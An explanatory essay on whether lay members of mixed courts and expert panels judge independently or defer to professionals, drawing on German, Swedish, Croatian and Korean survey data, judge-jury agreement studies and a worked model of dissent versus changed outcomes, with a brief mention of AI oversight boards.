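# Do lay members of mixed expert panels judge for themselves or defer to the experts?

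## What is a mixed panel, and what would count as independent judgment?

A mixed panel is a body in which lay members and professionals deliberate and decide together. A lay member lacks the professional training that defines the panel's work, such as a bricklayer on a criminal court or a retired teacher on a committee that reviews medical research. Much of what we know about such panels comes from mixed courts, where professional and lay judges sit together. *Judgment by Peers* (Hans, Diamond and colleagues, 2024) reports that close to two-thirds of the world's countries rely to some extent on lay people to decide criminal cases, counting juries and lay magistrates as well as mixed courts. In Germany, well over 100,000 people serve as lay judges, about 60,000 of them in criminal courts, according to association figures cited in *Understanding the German Mixed Tribunal* (Machura, 2016).

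A German lay judge has the same vote on guilt and sentence as a professional judge. Observers disagree about whether lay judges use that vote independently. *Jury Systems Around the World* (Hans, 2008) records that critics have derided the lay members of mixed courts as "nodders". But the legal scholar Gerhard Casper, who surveyed German presiding judges with Hans Zeisel in the early 1970s, concluded that German lay judges exercise independent judgment.

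The *Schöffengericht* is the German lower criminal court for cases in which the likely sentence is between two and four years in prison. It consists of a professional judge, who presides, and two lay judges, according to *Auszug GVG*, an extract from the Courts Constitution Act. The professional judge reads the case file and decides without the lay judges whether the charge should go to trial, because the statute published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz leaves decisions outside the main hearing to the professional. The lay judges, whose dates are drawn by lot each year, arrive on the morning of the sitting. In chambers the presiding judge introduces the case. Practice varies, and Machura found accounts of neutral outlines, of no explanation at all and of attempts to influence the lay judges unduly. In the courtroom the presiding judge questions witnesses first and introduces most of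 the other evidence. The lay judges may also ask questions but seldom do, partly because in criminal courts they have normally not seen the file. All three then withdraw to deliberate. The presiding judge leads the discussion and explains the law, and as a rule they talk until everyone seems to agree. If they vote formally, the younger lay judge votes first and the presiding judge last, and a conviction needs two of the three votes, according to Justizministerium Brandenburg's *Merkblatt für Schöffen*, the official leaflet for lay judges. The presiding judge then announces the verdict as the court's.

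### Mixed courts, juries and advisory committees

A jury also consists of lay people. The judge in a jury trial presides, rules on which evidence may come in and instructs the jurors on the law but, as Hans describes it, stays out of their deliberation. Jurors usually decide fewer questions than lay judges on a mixed court, however. An American jury decides the facts and leaves law, procedure and (outside capital cases, mostly) the sentence to the judge, whereas German lay judges take part in deciding all of these. A mixed court therefore gives lay people a say in more questions, but also gives the professional a far better opportunity to influence their answers.

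An advisory committee, such as one that advises a drug regulator on whether to approve a medicine, differs in another way. Its members may vote, but the body that receives the vote is free to decide otherwise. Juries in South Korea's criminal courts are also advisory. *Juries, Lay Judges, and Mixed Courts*, by Kutnjak Ivković, Diamond and colleagues, explains that their verdicts do not bind the judge because the constitution gives defendants a right to trial by a judge and because officials doubted that jurors were competent. A lay member's independence is therefore separate from their power. A Korean juror can reach an entirely independent view that the judge then sets aside. A German lay judge may have a decisive vote for five years and never use it against the professional judge.

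Mixed courts also vary, mainly in the number of lay and professional members and in how long lay members serve. In the French *cour d'assises*, the court for serious crimes, three professional judges deliberated with nine randomly selected citizens when Hans described it in 2008. Japan seats six lay people with three professionals and requires at least one professional in the majority. The Argentine province of Córdoba has eight lay members and three professionals. Japanese lay judges serve for one trial. German lay judges typically sit on four to eight days a year throughout their term, often hearing several cases in a day, so they gain experience and get to know the professionals' habits. Machura thinks this can help lay judges, since those who know a colleague's quirks can allow for them.

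German law also lets the prosecutor ask for a second professional judge on the *Schöffengericht*. Machura notes that, by some accounts, prosecutors do so when they fear the lay judges' influence. If these accounts are right, at least some prosecutors think lay judges can affect the court's decisions.

### Who the lay members are

There are three kinds of lay members, and Machura finds all of them in German courts. Representatives of the public, such as the lay judges in the burglary case, come from the general population and are distinctive only in not being lawyers. Expert lay members have relevant non-legal knowledge, such as experience of raising or teaching young people on a youth court, or of business on a commercial court. Delegates of an interest represent a group with a stake in the field. The standard example is labour courts, where employers and workers each supply half of the lay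 bench. The kinds overlap, since a trade union official on a labour court, for example, also knows a good deal about workplaces.

Not all lay judges serve as representatives of the public. Justiz NRW's *Ehrenamtliche Richterinnen und Richter* (2025) lists 21,674 lay judges in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia at the end of 2023. Fewer than half (9,967) sat in criminal courts, while 3,552 sat in labour courts and 603 heard commercial cases. A finding about one kind of lay member need not hold for another, especially since professional judges tend to have more respect for lay members who are experts.

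Different kinds of lay judge are selected in different ways. For the criminal courts, according to the City of Mainz, the municipality draws up a list of candidates that should adequately represent all groups of the population by gender, age, occupation and social status. Residents can put their own names forward. The council debates the list and votes on it, and an election committee then chooses lay judges for a five-year term. Some courts use lay judges with relevant expertise. Croatia requires lay judges in juvenile cases to have educational credentials or practical experience with young people, and Norway lets professional judges appoint experts in complex cases of economic crime. For the German labour courts, the authorities appoint lay judges from lists submitted by unions and employers' associations.

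The lay judges chosen by these procedures are not very representative of the population. Hans and colleagues conclude from studies in several countries that older male civil servants, and people with more education or money than the average citizen, are over-represented. They attribute this to political parties' influence on nominations and to courts' preference for reappointing lay judges whose background and attitudes resemble a judge's own. Citizenship rules exclude immigrants, even those who have lived in a country for many years. According to the official German leaflet, people under 25 or over 69 at the start of the term are also excluded in Germany. Machura describes German lay judges as mostly middle-class and well educated, close to the main political parties and in their fifties and sixties. That description rests largely on surveys from 1996–97 and 2000, and the parties' role may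 have shrunk since. In later figures from Saxony, thousands of people applied on their own and hardly any came through parties.

Self-nomination also lets extremists apply. Before the 2023 election of lay judges, extremist parties called on their members to stand, according to a federal government answer published by the Bundestag, and one far-right group urged its 150,000 Telegram subscribers to apply. *Reform des Schöffenrechts* (beck-aktuell, 2026) reports that the justice ministry has responded with a draft law that would bar anyone who cannot be relied on to uphold the constitutional order. Several local bodies need a two-thirds majority to elect lay judges, so a little over a third of the votes can block the election. Under the draft, sitting lay judges would then stay in office until their successors are elected.

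Lay judges who resemble the professional judge in age, schooling and politics will often see a case the same way without deferring. They are also a weaker check on the professional than a true cross-section of the public would be.

### Why seat them at all

One argument for lay members is that they improve decisions. When a group decides, someone has to state reasons and others can test the assumptions behind them. Three professional judges could do this too, but the state cannot afford three in every case. Lay people are also supposed to add something that extra professionals would not. Machura, Kutnjak Ivkovic and Hans (2023), in *Recent Developments about Lay Judges in the European Union*, point out that professional judges are usually highly educated and reasonably well-paid state employees, at some social distance from the people they judge, and that lay judges can draw on more varied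 life experience.

A related argument for lay judges appeals to community values. Sentencing and deciding whether someone acted reasonably both involve value judgments, and legal training gives nobody special authority over those. Lay judges are also independent of the institution that trains and shapes professional judges. The argument is stronger in countries with weaker courts. Hans lists reducing the power of incompetent, corrupt or out-of-touch judges among the claimed benefits of lay participation, and Kutnjak Ivković and colleagues trace the recent adoption of juries and mixed courts in Argentina, Spain and East Asia to public mistrust of the judiciary.

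The remaining reason to include lay members is legitimacy, since people may accept a decision more readily when ordinary citizens had a part in it. Unlike better fact-finding and community values, this benefit does not obviously require lay members to think for themselves. Their presence might be enough, at least until the public found out that they never disagreed with the experts. Legitimation here means making a decision more acceptable through the presence of lay members, whether or not they influenced it.

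The distinction now matters for AI oversight bodies, meaning the boards, committees and councils that review, advise on or decide about the development or use of AI systems. People who appoint a community member to one may want a different view, or may want the public to know that an outsider was present. Because these bodies are new, older mixed panels provide a longer record for judging how such a member is likely to act.

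### Independence, deference and agreement

Independent judgment means forming a view from the evidence and one's own values, and abandoning it only for reasons one finds convincing. Deference means adopting the professional's view because of who holds it, regardless of the reasons given. Plain agreement means that members already hold the same view when the discussion starts, which is compatible with independent judgment but does not test it.

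Agreement, persuasion and deference can all end in the same vote. Suppose that only a neighbour, who recognised the accused burglar across the street at dusk, ties him to one of the houses, and that the court convicts him by three votes to none. Both lay judges may have found the neighbour believable while they listened, as the professional judge did, in which case all three agreed. Or one lay judge may have had doubts about the light until the presiding judge pointed out that the neighbour had described a torn jacket, which the police later found in the man's flat. If the lay judge thought this over and was satisfied, that is still independent judgment. It is deference if the lay judge instead dropped those doubts because the presiding judge remarked that witnesses of this sort are generally right, and a judge ought to know. The written judgment would read the same in all three cases.

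Real deliberations are harder to classify. According to an Austrian study that Machura cites, professional judges may persuade a dissenting lay judge by invoking the usual practice of the courts, which only the professional knows. A German lay judge in Machura's own survey similarly said that lay judges often ask the presiding judge how similar cases ended, and that the answer can influence the decision. Citing past cases probably both gives a reason and appeals to authority. A lay judge can share the value of treating like cases alike, but needs someone to supply the facts about the other cases. A lay judge who takes the professional's word for what burglars usually get can still ask whether this burglar deserves it, but one who takes the professional's word for what he deserves is fully deferring.

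Disagreeing with the professional judge does not prove independence either. A lay judge who joined the bench at a political group's urging, and votes as the group would wish, forms no view from the evidence, even though they defer to nobody in the courtroom. The same is true of a labour court delegate who backs the employers' side in every case.

### Four things researchers measure

Researchers cannot observe why a lay member voted a certain way, so they study initial disagreement, recorded dissent, outvoting and changed outcomes, which are easier to observe. Secrecy makes all four harder to study. German lay judges must keep silent about the deliberation and the vote even after they leave office, and many countries also restrict research with jurors.

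Initial disagreement is the share of cases in which members hold different views when the deliberation begins. Researchers can get around the secrecy of jury deliberations because the judge forms an opinion separately. In their classic American study of 1966, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges whether they would have decided as the jury did. Casper and Zeisel later questioned presiding judges in Germany, but a presiding judge there has deliberated with the lay judges and can report only the doubts that somebody voiced. Memory is a further problem. Machura describes deliberations that flow along and leave many participants with the impression that the decision is pretty much what they had in mind all along. Asking them afterwards will tend to miss disagreements that the discussion resolved.

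Dissent is recorded only when a panel votes formally or writes an opinion, and German courts seldom vote formally. In Córdoba, the researcher María Inés Bergoglio was able to examine the final votes on 721 defendants tried by mixed courts between 2005 and 2017. But final votes do not show what happened during deliberation. Some lay members told interviewers that the professional judges had pressured them, and in 2017 the province's supreme court specified that lay members should first deliberate among themselves. In South Korea, about 80 per cent of juries end up unanimous, but jurors who cannot agree at first must consult the presiding judge, and nobody can tell how many of the unanimous verdicts followed such a consultation.

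Outvoting means that the lay members' votes prevail over the professional's. It is by definition rarer than dissent, since one lay judge can dissent but two must vote together to defeat the presiding judge of a *Schöffengericht*. The public learns of it mostly when someone is indiscreet. Machura mentions presiding judges who, after losing the vote, opened the announcement with "Nevertheless, the Schöffengericht has" instead of the usual "The court has". A count of outvotings also leaves out lay judges who persuaded the presiding judge before the vote.

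Changed outcomes are decisions that would have been different without the lay members, or with other lay members in their place. They come closest to what the debate is about, but they are the hardest to study by observing or questioning panel members, because doing so means comparing the actual decision with one that nobody made. Machura asked lay judges whether some cases would have ended differently had no lay judges taken part. Their answers are informed guesses, and may credit a fellow lay judge's influence as well as their own. The alternative is to compare verdicts without studying the deliberations. Where a lottery decides which lay members hear which case, systematic differences between their panels' verdicts must come from the members themselves. This comparison needs only the verdicts and the members' names. It can establish that a lay member changed the result, but not whether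 this happened through argument, through a vote or because the professional anticipated an objection.

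## How often do lay members disagree with the professionals or outvote them?

Researchers can rarely observe deliberations, so nearly all the figures on disagreement in European mixed courts come from participants who were questioned afterwards. The questions varied: some presiding judges described the lay judges they sat with, some lay judges described their last day in court, and others described all their years on the bench. The results range from 1 per cent to nearly 80 per cent, largely because the smallest figures are shares of cases, while the largest are shares of lay judges who think that at least some cases would have ended differently without lay people on the court.

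### What presiding judges report

*Lay Judges in the German Criminal Courts* (Casper and Zeisel, 1972) drew on a survey of presiding judges, and a German book followed in 1979. According to Machura, the 1979 book found that members of a criminal court generally come to the deliberation with a similar impression of the case, particularly when the defendant has pleaded guilty, and that lay judges have most influence when they clearly outnumber the professionals.

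Lay judges seldom changed a verdict, because they and the professionals usually held much the same view already. Casper concluded that lay judges do contribute independent judgment, which brings "the values, experiences, and judgments of the lay community" into the court's work, a purpose Casper compared to that of the American jury. Both points can be right, since a lay judge may, for example, independently reach the professional's view in nineteen cases and a different view in the twentieth.

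A presiding judge who says the lay judges thought for themselves is fairly persuasive, because the judge is admitting a limit to the professional's control. But the same judge is a poor source on how often lay judges disagreed, since the judge did not notice doubts they left unspoken.

The Austrian chapter of the 1979 book, by Ingrid Frassine, Karl Piska and Hans Zeisel, has the same weakness, since it too relies only on what professional judges said. The remark that judges invoke the courts' usual practice to bring dissenting lay judges round comes from this chapter, so some lay judges must have dissented. In *Geschworenen- und Schöffengericht* (2009), a paper on Austrian and German lay judges, Machura could find no other empirical study of the Austrian courts. The Austrian justice minister was then proposing that professional judges should decide on guilt together with the eight lay jurors,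 who had until then decided it alone. The president of the Austrian bar association objected that the judges' standing would sway the jurors so strongly that they could no longer decide freely. The 1979 chapter could hardly settle this dispute, because it was thirty years old and recorded only professional judges' opinions.

Other research from the 1970s is more about what lay influence depends on than how often it occurs. Ekkehard Klausa questioned professional and lay judges in several branches of the German courts and concluded that lay judges contribute positively only where the professionals accept them as partners. Machura notes that studies of Polish and Hungarian mixed courts from the same decade support a similar conclusion.

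### What lay judges report

Machura asked lay judges these questions directly. In 1996–97, 151 lay judges at the lower criminal court in Bochum filled in a questionnaire, and 51 of them also gave interviews of half an hour to two hours. Machura then compared the results with the answers of 417 lay judges in Frankfurt, which has the busiest criminal court in Germany. A second study, in 2000, covered 301 lay judges in Hesse and Saxony-Anhalt at administrative courts, which hear citizens' complaints against public authorities.

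Fewer than a fifth of the criminal-court lay judges said they had stated a different opinion during deliberations, according to Hans. By contrast, 74 per cent of the administrative lay judges said that during their most recent service they had at least sometimes argued for a different opinion from a professional judge's, and 60 per cent said they had done so against the presiding judge. Thirty-eight per cent said they had at least sometimes prevailed against a professional judge, and 31 per cent against the presiding judge. The median answer to both questions about prevailing was "hardly".

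Administrative lay judges probably don't speak up four times as often as lay judges in the criminal courts. The two questionnaires may have worded the question differently, and Machura warns that the disagreements administrative lay judges reported were not necessarily serious, so minor quibbles may have counted. But part of the difference could be real, because it is easier to argue with professional judges after reading the same papers. Administrative lay judges have a right to read the case file, and about six in ten had read it before or during the hearing, whereas lay judges in the criminal courts normally see no file.

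Machura reports that lay judges in Bochum and Frankfurt more often said they had prevailed against a professional judge than administrative lay judges did. This cannot be a share of everyone who answered if, as Hans's figure suggests, fewer than a fifth had voiced a different opinion. It may be a success rate among those who had disagreed, or Hans's figure may cover a narrower kind of disagreement. Either way, the criminal-court lay judges who objected seem to have had a better chance of prevailing. The makeup of the bench would explain this. Lay judges outnumber the professional on the lower criminal court, but an administrative court may have three professionals and two lay judges and decide by simple majority, so its lay judges cannot prevail without winning over a professional.

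Machura also asked the lay judges whether, over their whole service, the court would have decided differently without lay people. In Bochum 66 per cent answered "in some cases" and a further 11 per cent "in most" or "in almost all". In Frankfurt the figures were 63 and 10 per cent. About a fifth in each court chose "almost never". Among the administrative lay judges 53 per cent chose "almost never", and the other 47 per cent thought lay members had made a difference in at least some cases.

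Machura describes the Bochum court as friendly to lay judges, with something of a family atmosphere, while Frankfurt's professional judges were keener to get through cases quickly. Yet Bochum's lay judges reported more influence than Frankfurt's by only five percentage points, or about two points when those who gave no answer are left out. Either the atmosphere did little to change lay judges' influence, or it did little to change their opinion of it.

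### Squaring the two results

Fewer than a fifth of the criminal-court lay judges said they had voiced disagreement, yet more than 70 per cent thought that lay judges had changed results. These figures are compatible, since they probably cover different periods. Machura's questions about getting one's way in the deliberation concerned the most recent service, and the question about voicing a divergent opinion probably did too. The question about changed results covered the whole time since the respondent first took office and included the influence of fellow lay judges.

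A lay judge who sat four to eight days a year through the four-year term then in force served for 16 to 32 days. Someone who disagreed aloud on one day in five would have done so three to six times in the term. If this lay judge heard sixty cases, and lay members changed the result in one case out of fifty, the chance of having sat in at least one changed case would be 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70 per cent. A large majority of lay judges could therefore remember such a case even if lay members very rarely changed the result.

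This does not fully account for the Frankfurt answers. Machura questioned the lay judges there early in their term, and 54 per cent were in their first year. If a newcomer had heard fifteen cases, the same rate of one changed result in fifty would give only a 26 per cent chance of having seen one. Even if every more experienced lay judge had seen one, the overall figure would be about 60 per cent, and the survey found 72. A lay judge who had seen one changed case in sixty might also reasonably have ticked "almost never". So either lay judges changed results more often than one time in fifty, or many respondents were counting smaller things, such as a somewhat shorter sentence after some discussion. The second explanation seems likelier, at least for a good part of the answers. Machura writes that in most cases discussion settles and refines a decision on which the judges already broadly agree,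 and the question did not distinguish a changed verdict from a changed sentence.

Christoph Rennig, whose 1993 book Machura calls the most thorough study of how German lay and professional judges decide, had asked the same question earlier. Rennig concluded from the answers that participants thought lay judges generally had relatively little influence on judgments. Readers can evidently take "some cases" to mean a lot or a little, depending on what they expected.

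Some lay judges also disagreed without affecting the outcome. One wrote on Machura's questionnaire that a hearing had been more like a cabaret, because the judge greeted the defendant as an old acquaintance and then passed a sentence that the lay judge thought too mild. Another wrote that the presiding judge's political views often decided the sentence, especially in drug cases. These disagreements would not necessarily have shown up in a vote.

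### Disagreement case by case

Two sources give rates per case, which are easier to compare. In a study published in 2011, Glöckner and Landsberg mostly ran decision-making experiments with 67 German lay judges, but they also asked them about their real service. According to Machura's summary, most said that they contributed to deliberations and offered dissenting opinions, and they would have favoured a different decision from the professional judge's in 4 to 5 per cent of all cases. For a lay judge with sixty cases in a term, that is about three disagreements, near the bottom of the range that the Bochum and Frankfurt answers suggest. The sample is small, but the question was about private preferences, so the answers should include disagreements that the lay judges never voiced.

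For Sweden, Hans gives an even lower rate, taken from work by Sanja Kutnjak Ivković: lay and professional judges disagree in only 1 to 3 per cent of criminal cases, even though Swedish lay judges are political nominees, who might be expected to be more combative. Some of these lay judges told an interviewer that the records miss a good deal of disagreement. Jokkala's *You May Observe Different Opinions among Lay Judges*, which grew out of a 2007 thesis at Stockholm University, takes its title from the complaint that opinions differ but "on paper it looks as if they all agree". If they are right, the 1 to 3 per cent figure is a better measure of the disagreement that remains after discussion than of the disagreement at the start.

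Swedish lay judges sometimes outvote the professional judge. In February 2018 the lay judges of one district court decided an assault case against the professional judge's opinion, and the public criticism that followed revived the debate about whether Sweden should keep lay judges. Rundberg (2022), in *Lay judges and the Swedish rule of law*, analysed district-court cases in which lay judges had outvoted the professional, including the written reasons that the dissenting side gave. Because Rundberg chose the cases for their outcome, the study doesn't show how common outvoting is.

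An outvoting rate means little in Germany, because so few courts take a vote. A court president told Machura that in almost four decades on the bench there had never been a formal vote. Maira Baderschneider, who interviewed 24 professional and lay judges from administrative courts for a 2010 book, also found none. Some presiding judges routinely hold a vote, and Machura writes that the lay judges very occasionally win. Where votes are not routine, a presiding judge who senses that both lay judges oppose a conviction will presumably give way without one.

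### Two accounts of the same deliberations

*Lay Participation in Decision Making* (Ivkovic, 1997) looked at how professional and lay judges interacted in criminal courts in two regions of Croatia. (Ivkovic is the Kutnjak Ivković of the Swedish figure.) The 1993 fieldwork used detailed questionnaires for 175 lay judges, 56 professional judges, 40 state attorneys and 102 other attorneys. Hans reports that most professional judges thought lay judges contributed infrequently and that their contributions were only somewhat important. The lay judges said they commented more often than that, but a strong majority of each group said that disagreement arose in only a few cases at most.

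Lay judges and professionals both say open disagreement is rare, and their agreement is some of the best survey evidence on the subject. Lay judges have a motive to exaggerate their part and professionals have a motive to play it down, and the Croatian answers about who contributed what differ as those motives would predict. Neither motive explains why both groups call open disagreement rare. The answers can't be turned into a percentage, however, because "a few cases" means a different number to a professional who sits every week than to a lay judge who sits a few days a year.

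The difference between the two accounts also affects how scholars summarise the field. Hans concludes from the research on mixed courts that lay judges participate little and that, when they disagree with the professionals, they are mostly the ones who change their votes. Machura writes that lay judges usually take an active part in the deliberation, and 70 per cent of the administrative lay judges said they had taken part "very often" or "quite often". But those are the lay judges' own descriptions. In *Interaction Between Lay Assessors and Professional Judges in German Mixed Courts*, Machura (2001) writes that outside observers of trials regularly remark on how passive lay judges are, and attributes this largely to how little the lay judges know about the case. Their silence in the courtroom is not good evidence about the deliberation, though, because by then they have heard the whole case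 and the observers are no longer present.

Respondents' attitudes may also affect their answers. In Croatia, the judges and attorneys who thought well of mixed courts also reported that lay judges asked more and better questions. They may have remembered more questions because they liked the courts, or come to like the courts because the lay judges they worked with asked good questions. The lay judges may also have asked good questions because the judge made them welcome. A survey taken at one point in time cannot separate these explanations. Similar caution applies to the answers of the German lay judges, about 80 per cent of whom were satisfied with their role and willing to serve another term, because people who enjoy an office have some reason to believe that they make a difference in it.

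Surveys can also understate lay judges' influence, because those who forget a disagreement that the discussion resolved will report neither the disagreement nor their influence. Since the two errors work in opposite directions, the survey figures cannot safely be treated as upper or lower limits. They are more useful for comparing groups who answered the same question. For example, the gap between criminal and administrative lay judges on changed results is 25 percentage points or more, which is too wide to attribute to vanity.

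Most of the German figures are now old. Machura argued in 2016 that their age matters less than one might think, because the rules on the roles of lay and professional judges have largely stood since the mid-1970s and later studies have had similar findings to the earliest ones. But the courts now use lay judges in fewer cases. Małolepszy and Głuchowski (2018), in *Participation of Lay Judges in Criminal Proceedings in Poland and Germany*, describe trials in both countries as increasingly conducted by professional judges alone. According to a 2013 count that Machura cites, panels with lay judges hear only about 11 per cent of cases in Germany's local criminal courts. The prosecution, defence and judge also settle many cases by a deal, which can leave the lay judges with little to deliberate about. A disagreement rate of 4 or 5 per cent therefore applies to only a small share of the courts'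 cases.

The percentages in the table come from two of the 18 EU member states that have mixed criminal courts, according to Machura and colleagues. The first column of results gives shares of cases and the other three give shares of lay judges, so figures should not be compared across columns.

| Court and date | Who answered | Cases with disagreement | Lay judges who had voiced a different view | Lay judges who had prevailed at least sometimes | Lay judges who thought some results would have differed without lay members |
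|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German criminal courts, 1972 and 1979 | Presiding judges | Similar first impressions as a rule | – | – | – |
| Bochum criminal court, 1996–97 | 151 lay judges | – | Under 20% (with Frankfurt) | – | 78% |
| Frankfurt criminal court, 1997 | 417 lay judges | – | Under 20% (with Bochum) | – | 72% |
| Administrative courts, Hesse and Saxony-Anhalt, 2000 | 301 lay judges | – | 74% at least sometimes | 38% | 47% |
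| German criminal courts, 2011 | 67 lay judges | 4–5% | – | – | – |
| Croatian criminal courts, 1993 | 175 lay and 56 professional judges | "A few" at most, in the view of most in both groups | – | – | – |
| Swedish criminal courts, published 2007 | – | 1–3% | – | – | – |

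## Does a low dissent rate show deference?

A low dissent rate suggests deference only if lay and professional judges would disagree more often when judging independently. The rates reported for German and Swedish criminal courts lie between 1 and 5 per cent of cases, and critics who call lay judges "nodders" conclude that they must be adopting the professional's view. These critics don't state how often they would expect independent people to disagree about the same cases. A rate of 3 per cent looks suspicious if they would disagree in one case out of four, but it is about what independent judgment would produce if they would disagree in one out of thirty.

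### Most cases are clear

Machura objects to American scholars' habit of judging European mixed courts by how often lay judges outvote the professionals. German police and prosecutors mostly pursue cases in which they expect a conviction, and a judge checks the file before the trial, so most weak cases drop out before lay judges hear them. German mixed courts also try defendants who admit the offence, whereas in the United States such defendants usually make a plea bargain and never face a jury.

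A dissent rate misses much of the disagreement about punishment, which is the main open question in many of a mixed court's cases. When a defendant has confessed, the court has little left to decide except the sentence. Three members choosing a prison term separately would seldom pick the same number of months, but settling on a figure in between doesn't count as dissent.

Clear cases weaken the argument for deference without supporting independence, since a lay judge who always defers would vote the same way in them.

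### How often do people who decide separately agree?

Studies of juries offer a baseline, because the judge and jury hear the same trial but reach their views separately. In Kalven and Zeisel's American study, as summarised in *What Difference Does a Jury Make?* (Hans, 2012), judge and jury agreed in 78 per cent of criminal trials, with both favouring conviction in 64 per cent and acquittal in 14 per cent. In 19 per cent, the jury acquitted a defendant whom the judge would have convicted, and the reverse happened in only 3 per cent.

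Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, repeated the comparison with more than 300 serious criminal trials from Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Before they knew the jury's verdict, the judges wrote down the one they would have given. Judges and juries again agreed in more than 70 per cent of cases, and juries were again much more likely than judges to acquit. Judges convicted more often than juries mainly when the evidence was of medium strength, while complicated evidence or law explained little of the disagreement. Judges apparently need less proof than juries to convict.

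In 2008, Hans compared agreement between judges and juries, typically 64 to 80 per cent of cases, with agreement among members of mixed courts, more than 90 per cent. Hans suggested that the gap might be the best available estimate of how much members of a mixed court influence one another in deliberation. It also follows from the judge-jury figures that lay judges would agree with professionals in most cases even without being influenced by them.

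The gap is an unreliable estimate of influence because the two kinds of court hear different cases. Suppose that lay people and professionals who decided separately would agree in 78 per cent of contested trials and in every trial with a confession. If half of a mixed court's defendants confessed, the overall agreement rate would be 89 per cent even without any influence. High conviction rates also raise agreement. Two people who each independently convicted 97 per cent of defendants at random would agree in 94 per cent of cases. In Kalven and Zeisel's trials, where the judges would have convicted 83 per cent of defendants and the juries convicted 67 per cent, the rate of agreement expected by chance is 61 per cent.

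The comparison has other weaknesses. Lay judges in Europe often hear evidence that British and American courts keep from juries, so they share more information with the professional judge than jurors do. The American judges' verdicts were hypothetical, and Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the judges might have decided differently if their verdicts had counted. Even a perfect estimate of influence would include cases where the professional convinced the lay judges with good reasons and cases where the lay judges convinced the professional.

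South Korea is a closer comparison, because judge and jury both give a real verdict in the same case and the trials include confessions. *Judge‐Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2013) covers every jury trial in the system's first three years. Judge and jury agreed on the verdict in 91.4 per cent of them, while the jury alone favoured acquittal in 7.4 per cent and the judge alone in 1.2 per cent. In Han and Park's *Citizen Participation in Criminal Trials of Korea*, which covers 574 trials over four years, they agreed in 90.6 per cent. Defendants had confessed in 167 of these trials. If judge and jury agreed in all of those, the 54 disagreements fell among the 407 contested trials, a rate of about 13 per cent. That is well below the American rate, but several times the rate of disagreement that participants report from European mixed courts.

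Korean judges and juries can influence each other's decisions, however. Jurors who cannot agree must consult the judge, and a majority of any jury may ask to hear the judge's opinion. The judge, in turn, rules after learning the jury's verdict. Under the statute, quoted by the Library of Congress (2022), that advisory verdict goes into the trial record. According to *Jury Trial Becoming a Haven for Sex Offenders*, a newsletter article from The Blue Roof, a judge who departs from the verdict must also explain why, and this has been enough to make judges follow juries in most cases.

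Figures by court suggest that local practice matters as well. According to Supreme Court data for the first nine years, reported by the legal news site LawFact, courts nationwide followed the jury in an average of 93.1 per cent of trials. The court in Cheongju did so in all 66 of its trials, and the one in nearby Daejeon in 137 out of 161. Judges in Cheongju may have been readier to accept a jury's view, or may have had clearer cases.

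These kinds of contact raise the Korean agreement rate above what fully separate decisions would give, but the way cases reach a jury probably lowers it. Defendants have to request a jury, and fewer than 3 per cent of eligible cases go before one. A defendant has most reason to ask when jurors seem likely to be more sympathetic than the judge, which is also when jury and judge are likely to disagree.

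The Korean trials therefore suggest that lay people who deliberate largely on their own disagree with judges in very roughly one case in ten. The rates in European mixed courts are lower, at 1 to 5 per cent, but either deference or stricter filtering of cases before trial could explain the difference. Sentencing offers little further evidence. Korean judges' sentences were within a year of the jurors' majority opinion in 92.6 per cent of convictions, but the judge had explained the range of punishment and discussed it with the jurors before they gave that opinion.

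Conviction rates rose after the Vichy regime turned the French all-citizen jury into a mixed court, where professionals deliberated with lay people. Hans warns that the law, or the kinds of cases that came to trial, may also have changed. Even if the new courts caused the rise, part of it may have come from the professionals' own votes rather than from their influence on lay members.

### Dissent and changed outcomes can move apart

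Recorded dissent is also a poor measure of how often lay members affect results. In an invented court, one professional and two lay judges decide by majority. One case in ten is contested, and all three judges agree on the rest. In a contested case, each lay judge independently has a 0.3 probability of disagreeing with the professional.

In a contested case, the chance that at least one of the two lay judges disagrees with the professional is 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, which amounts to 5.1 per cent of all cases. The chance that both disagree is 0.3², or 0.09, which amounts to 0.9 per cent of all cases. The lay judges can outvote the professional only in that 0.9 per cent. In the other 4.2 per cent, a single lay judge disagrees and is outvoted two to one.

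If every lay judge who stands alone votes with the majority to spare the court a split decision, recorded dissent falls from 5.1 to 0.9 per cent of cases, but no result changes. Economists call it dissent aversion when members switch votes that could not have affected the outcome. The drop would not show that the lay judges had become submissive, because they would have as much power over results as before.

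A court could also have a healthy-looking dissent rate even though its lay judges never affect a decision. Suppose that a lay judge who disagrees alone always records the dissent, but that whenever both lay judges disagree with the professional, the professional persuades one of them to switch. Recorded dissent stays at 5.1 per cent, because one dissenter remains in each of those cases, but the lay judges no longer change any results. This is a sway effect, because the switched vote was decisive.

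The example's figures are plausible. Each invented lay judge privately disagrees in 3 per cent of all cases, and the German lay judges who reported their own rate in the 2011 study put it at 4 to 5 per cent. The assumption that a lone lay judge never prevails also has some support. *Influence of Lay Assessors and Giving Reasons for the Judgement* (Rennig 2001) reports anecdotal evidence that lay judges have almost no chance of prevailing in the three-member court unless they take a common position. The least realistic assumption is that the two lay judges disagree independently, because people who have heard the same witnesses tend to doubt the same cases. If the two always thought alike, they would oppose the professional together in 3 per cent of cases and never alone.

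People also hide disagreement when no professional is in the room. In *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans (2009) analysed questionnaires that asked nearly 3,500 jurors in the same four American cities what verdict they would have given as a "one-person jury". More than a third would have decided against their jury's decision, although only about 6 per cent of criminal juries fail to reach a verdict. Some jurors may have reported their opinion from before the deliberation, so the share who remained unconvinced could be smaller. Still, many had evidently given way to other lay people. A lay judge might therefore drop an objection because of the professional's status, but also because being outnumbered is uncomfortable.

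### Influence without any disagreement

A presiding judge who expects both lay judges to object to three years in prison may propose two and a half. The lay judges accept and nobody would report a disagreement, but the judge's expectation of their objection has shortened the sentence. Suppose that the presiding judge in the invented court foresaw every case in which both lay judges would object and gave way beforehand, and that any lay judge who disagreed alone also gave way. Recorded dissent would fall to zero, but the lay judges would still change 0.9 per cent of results.

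| What happens in the invented court | Cases with recorded dissent | Results the lay judges change |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes as they think | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| Lay judges who stand alone give way | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| One of two opposing lay judges always gives way | 5.1% | 0% |
| The professional adjusts to joint opposition in advance, and lay judges who stand alone give way | 0% | 0.9% |
| Lay judges always adopt the professional's view | 0% | 0% |

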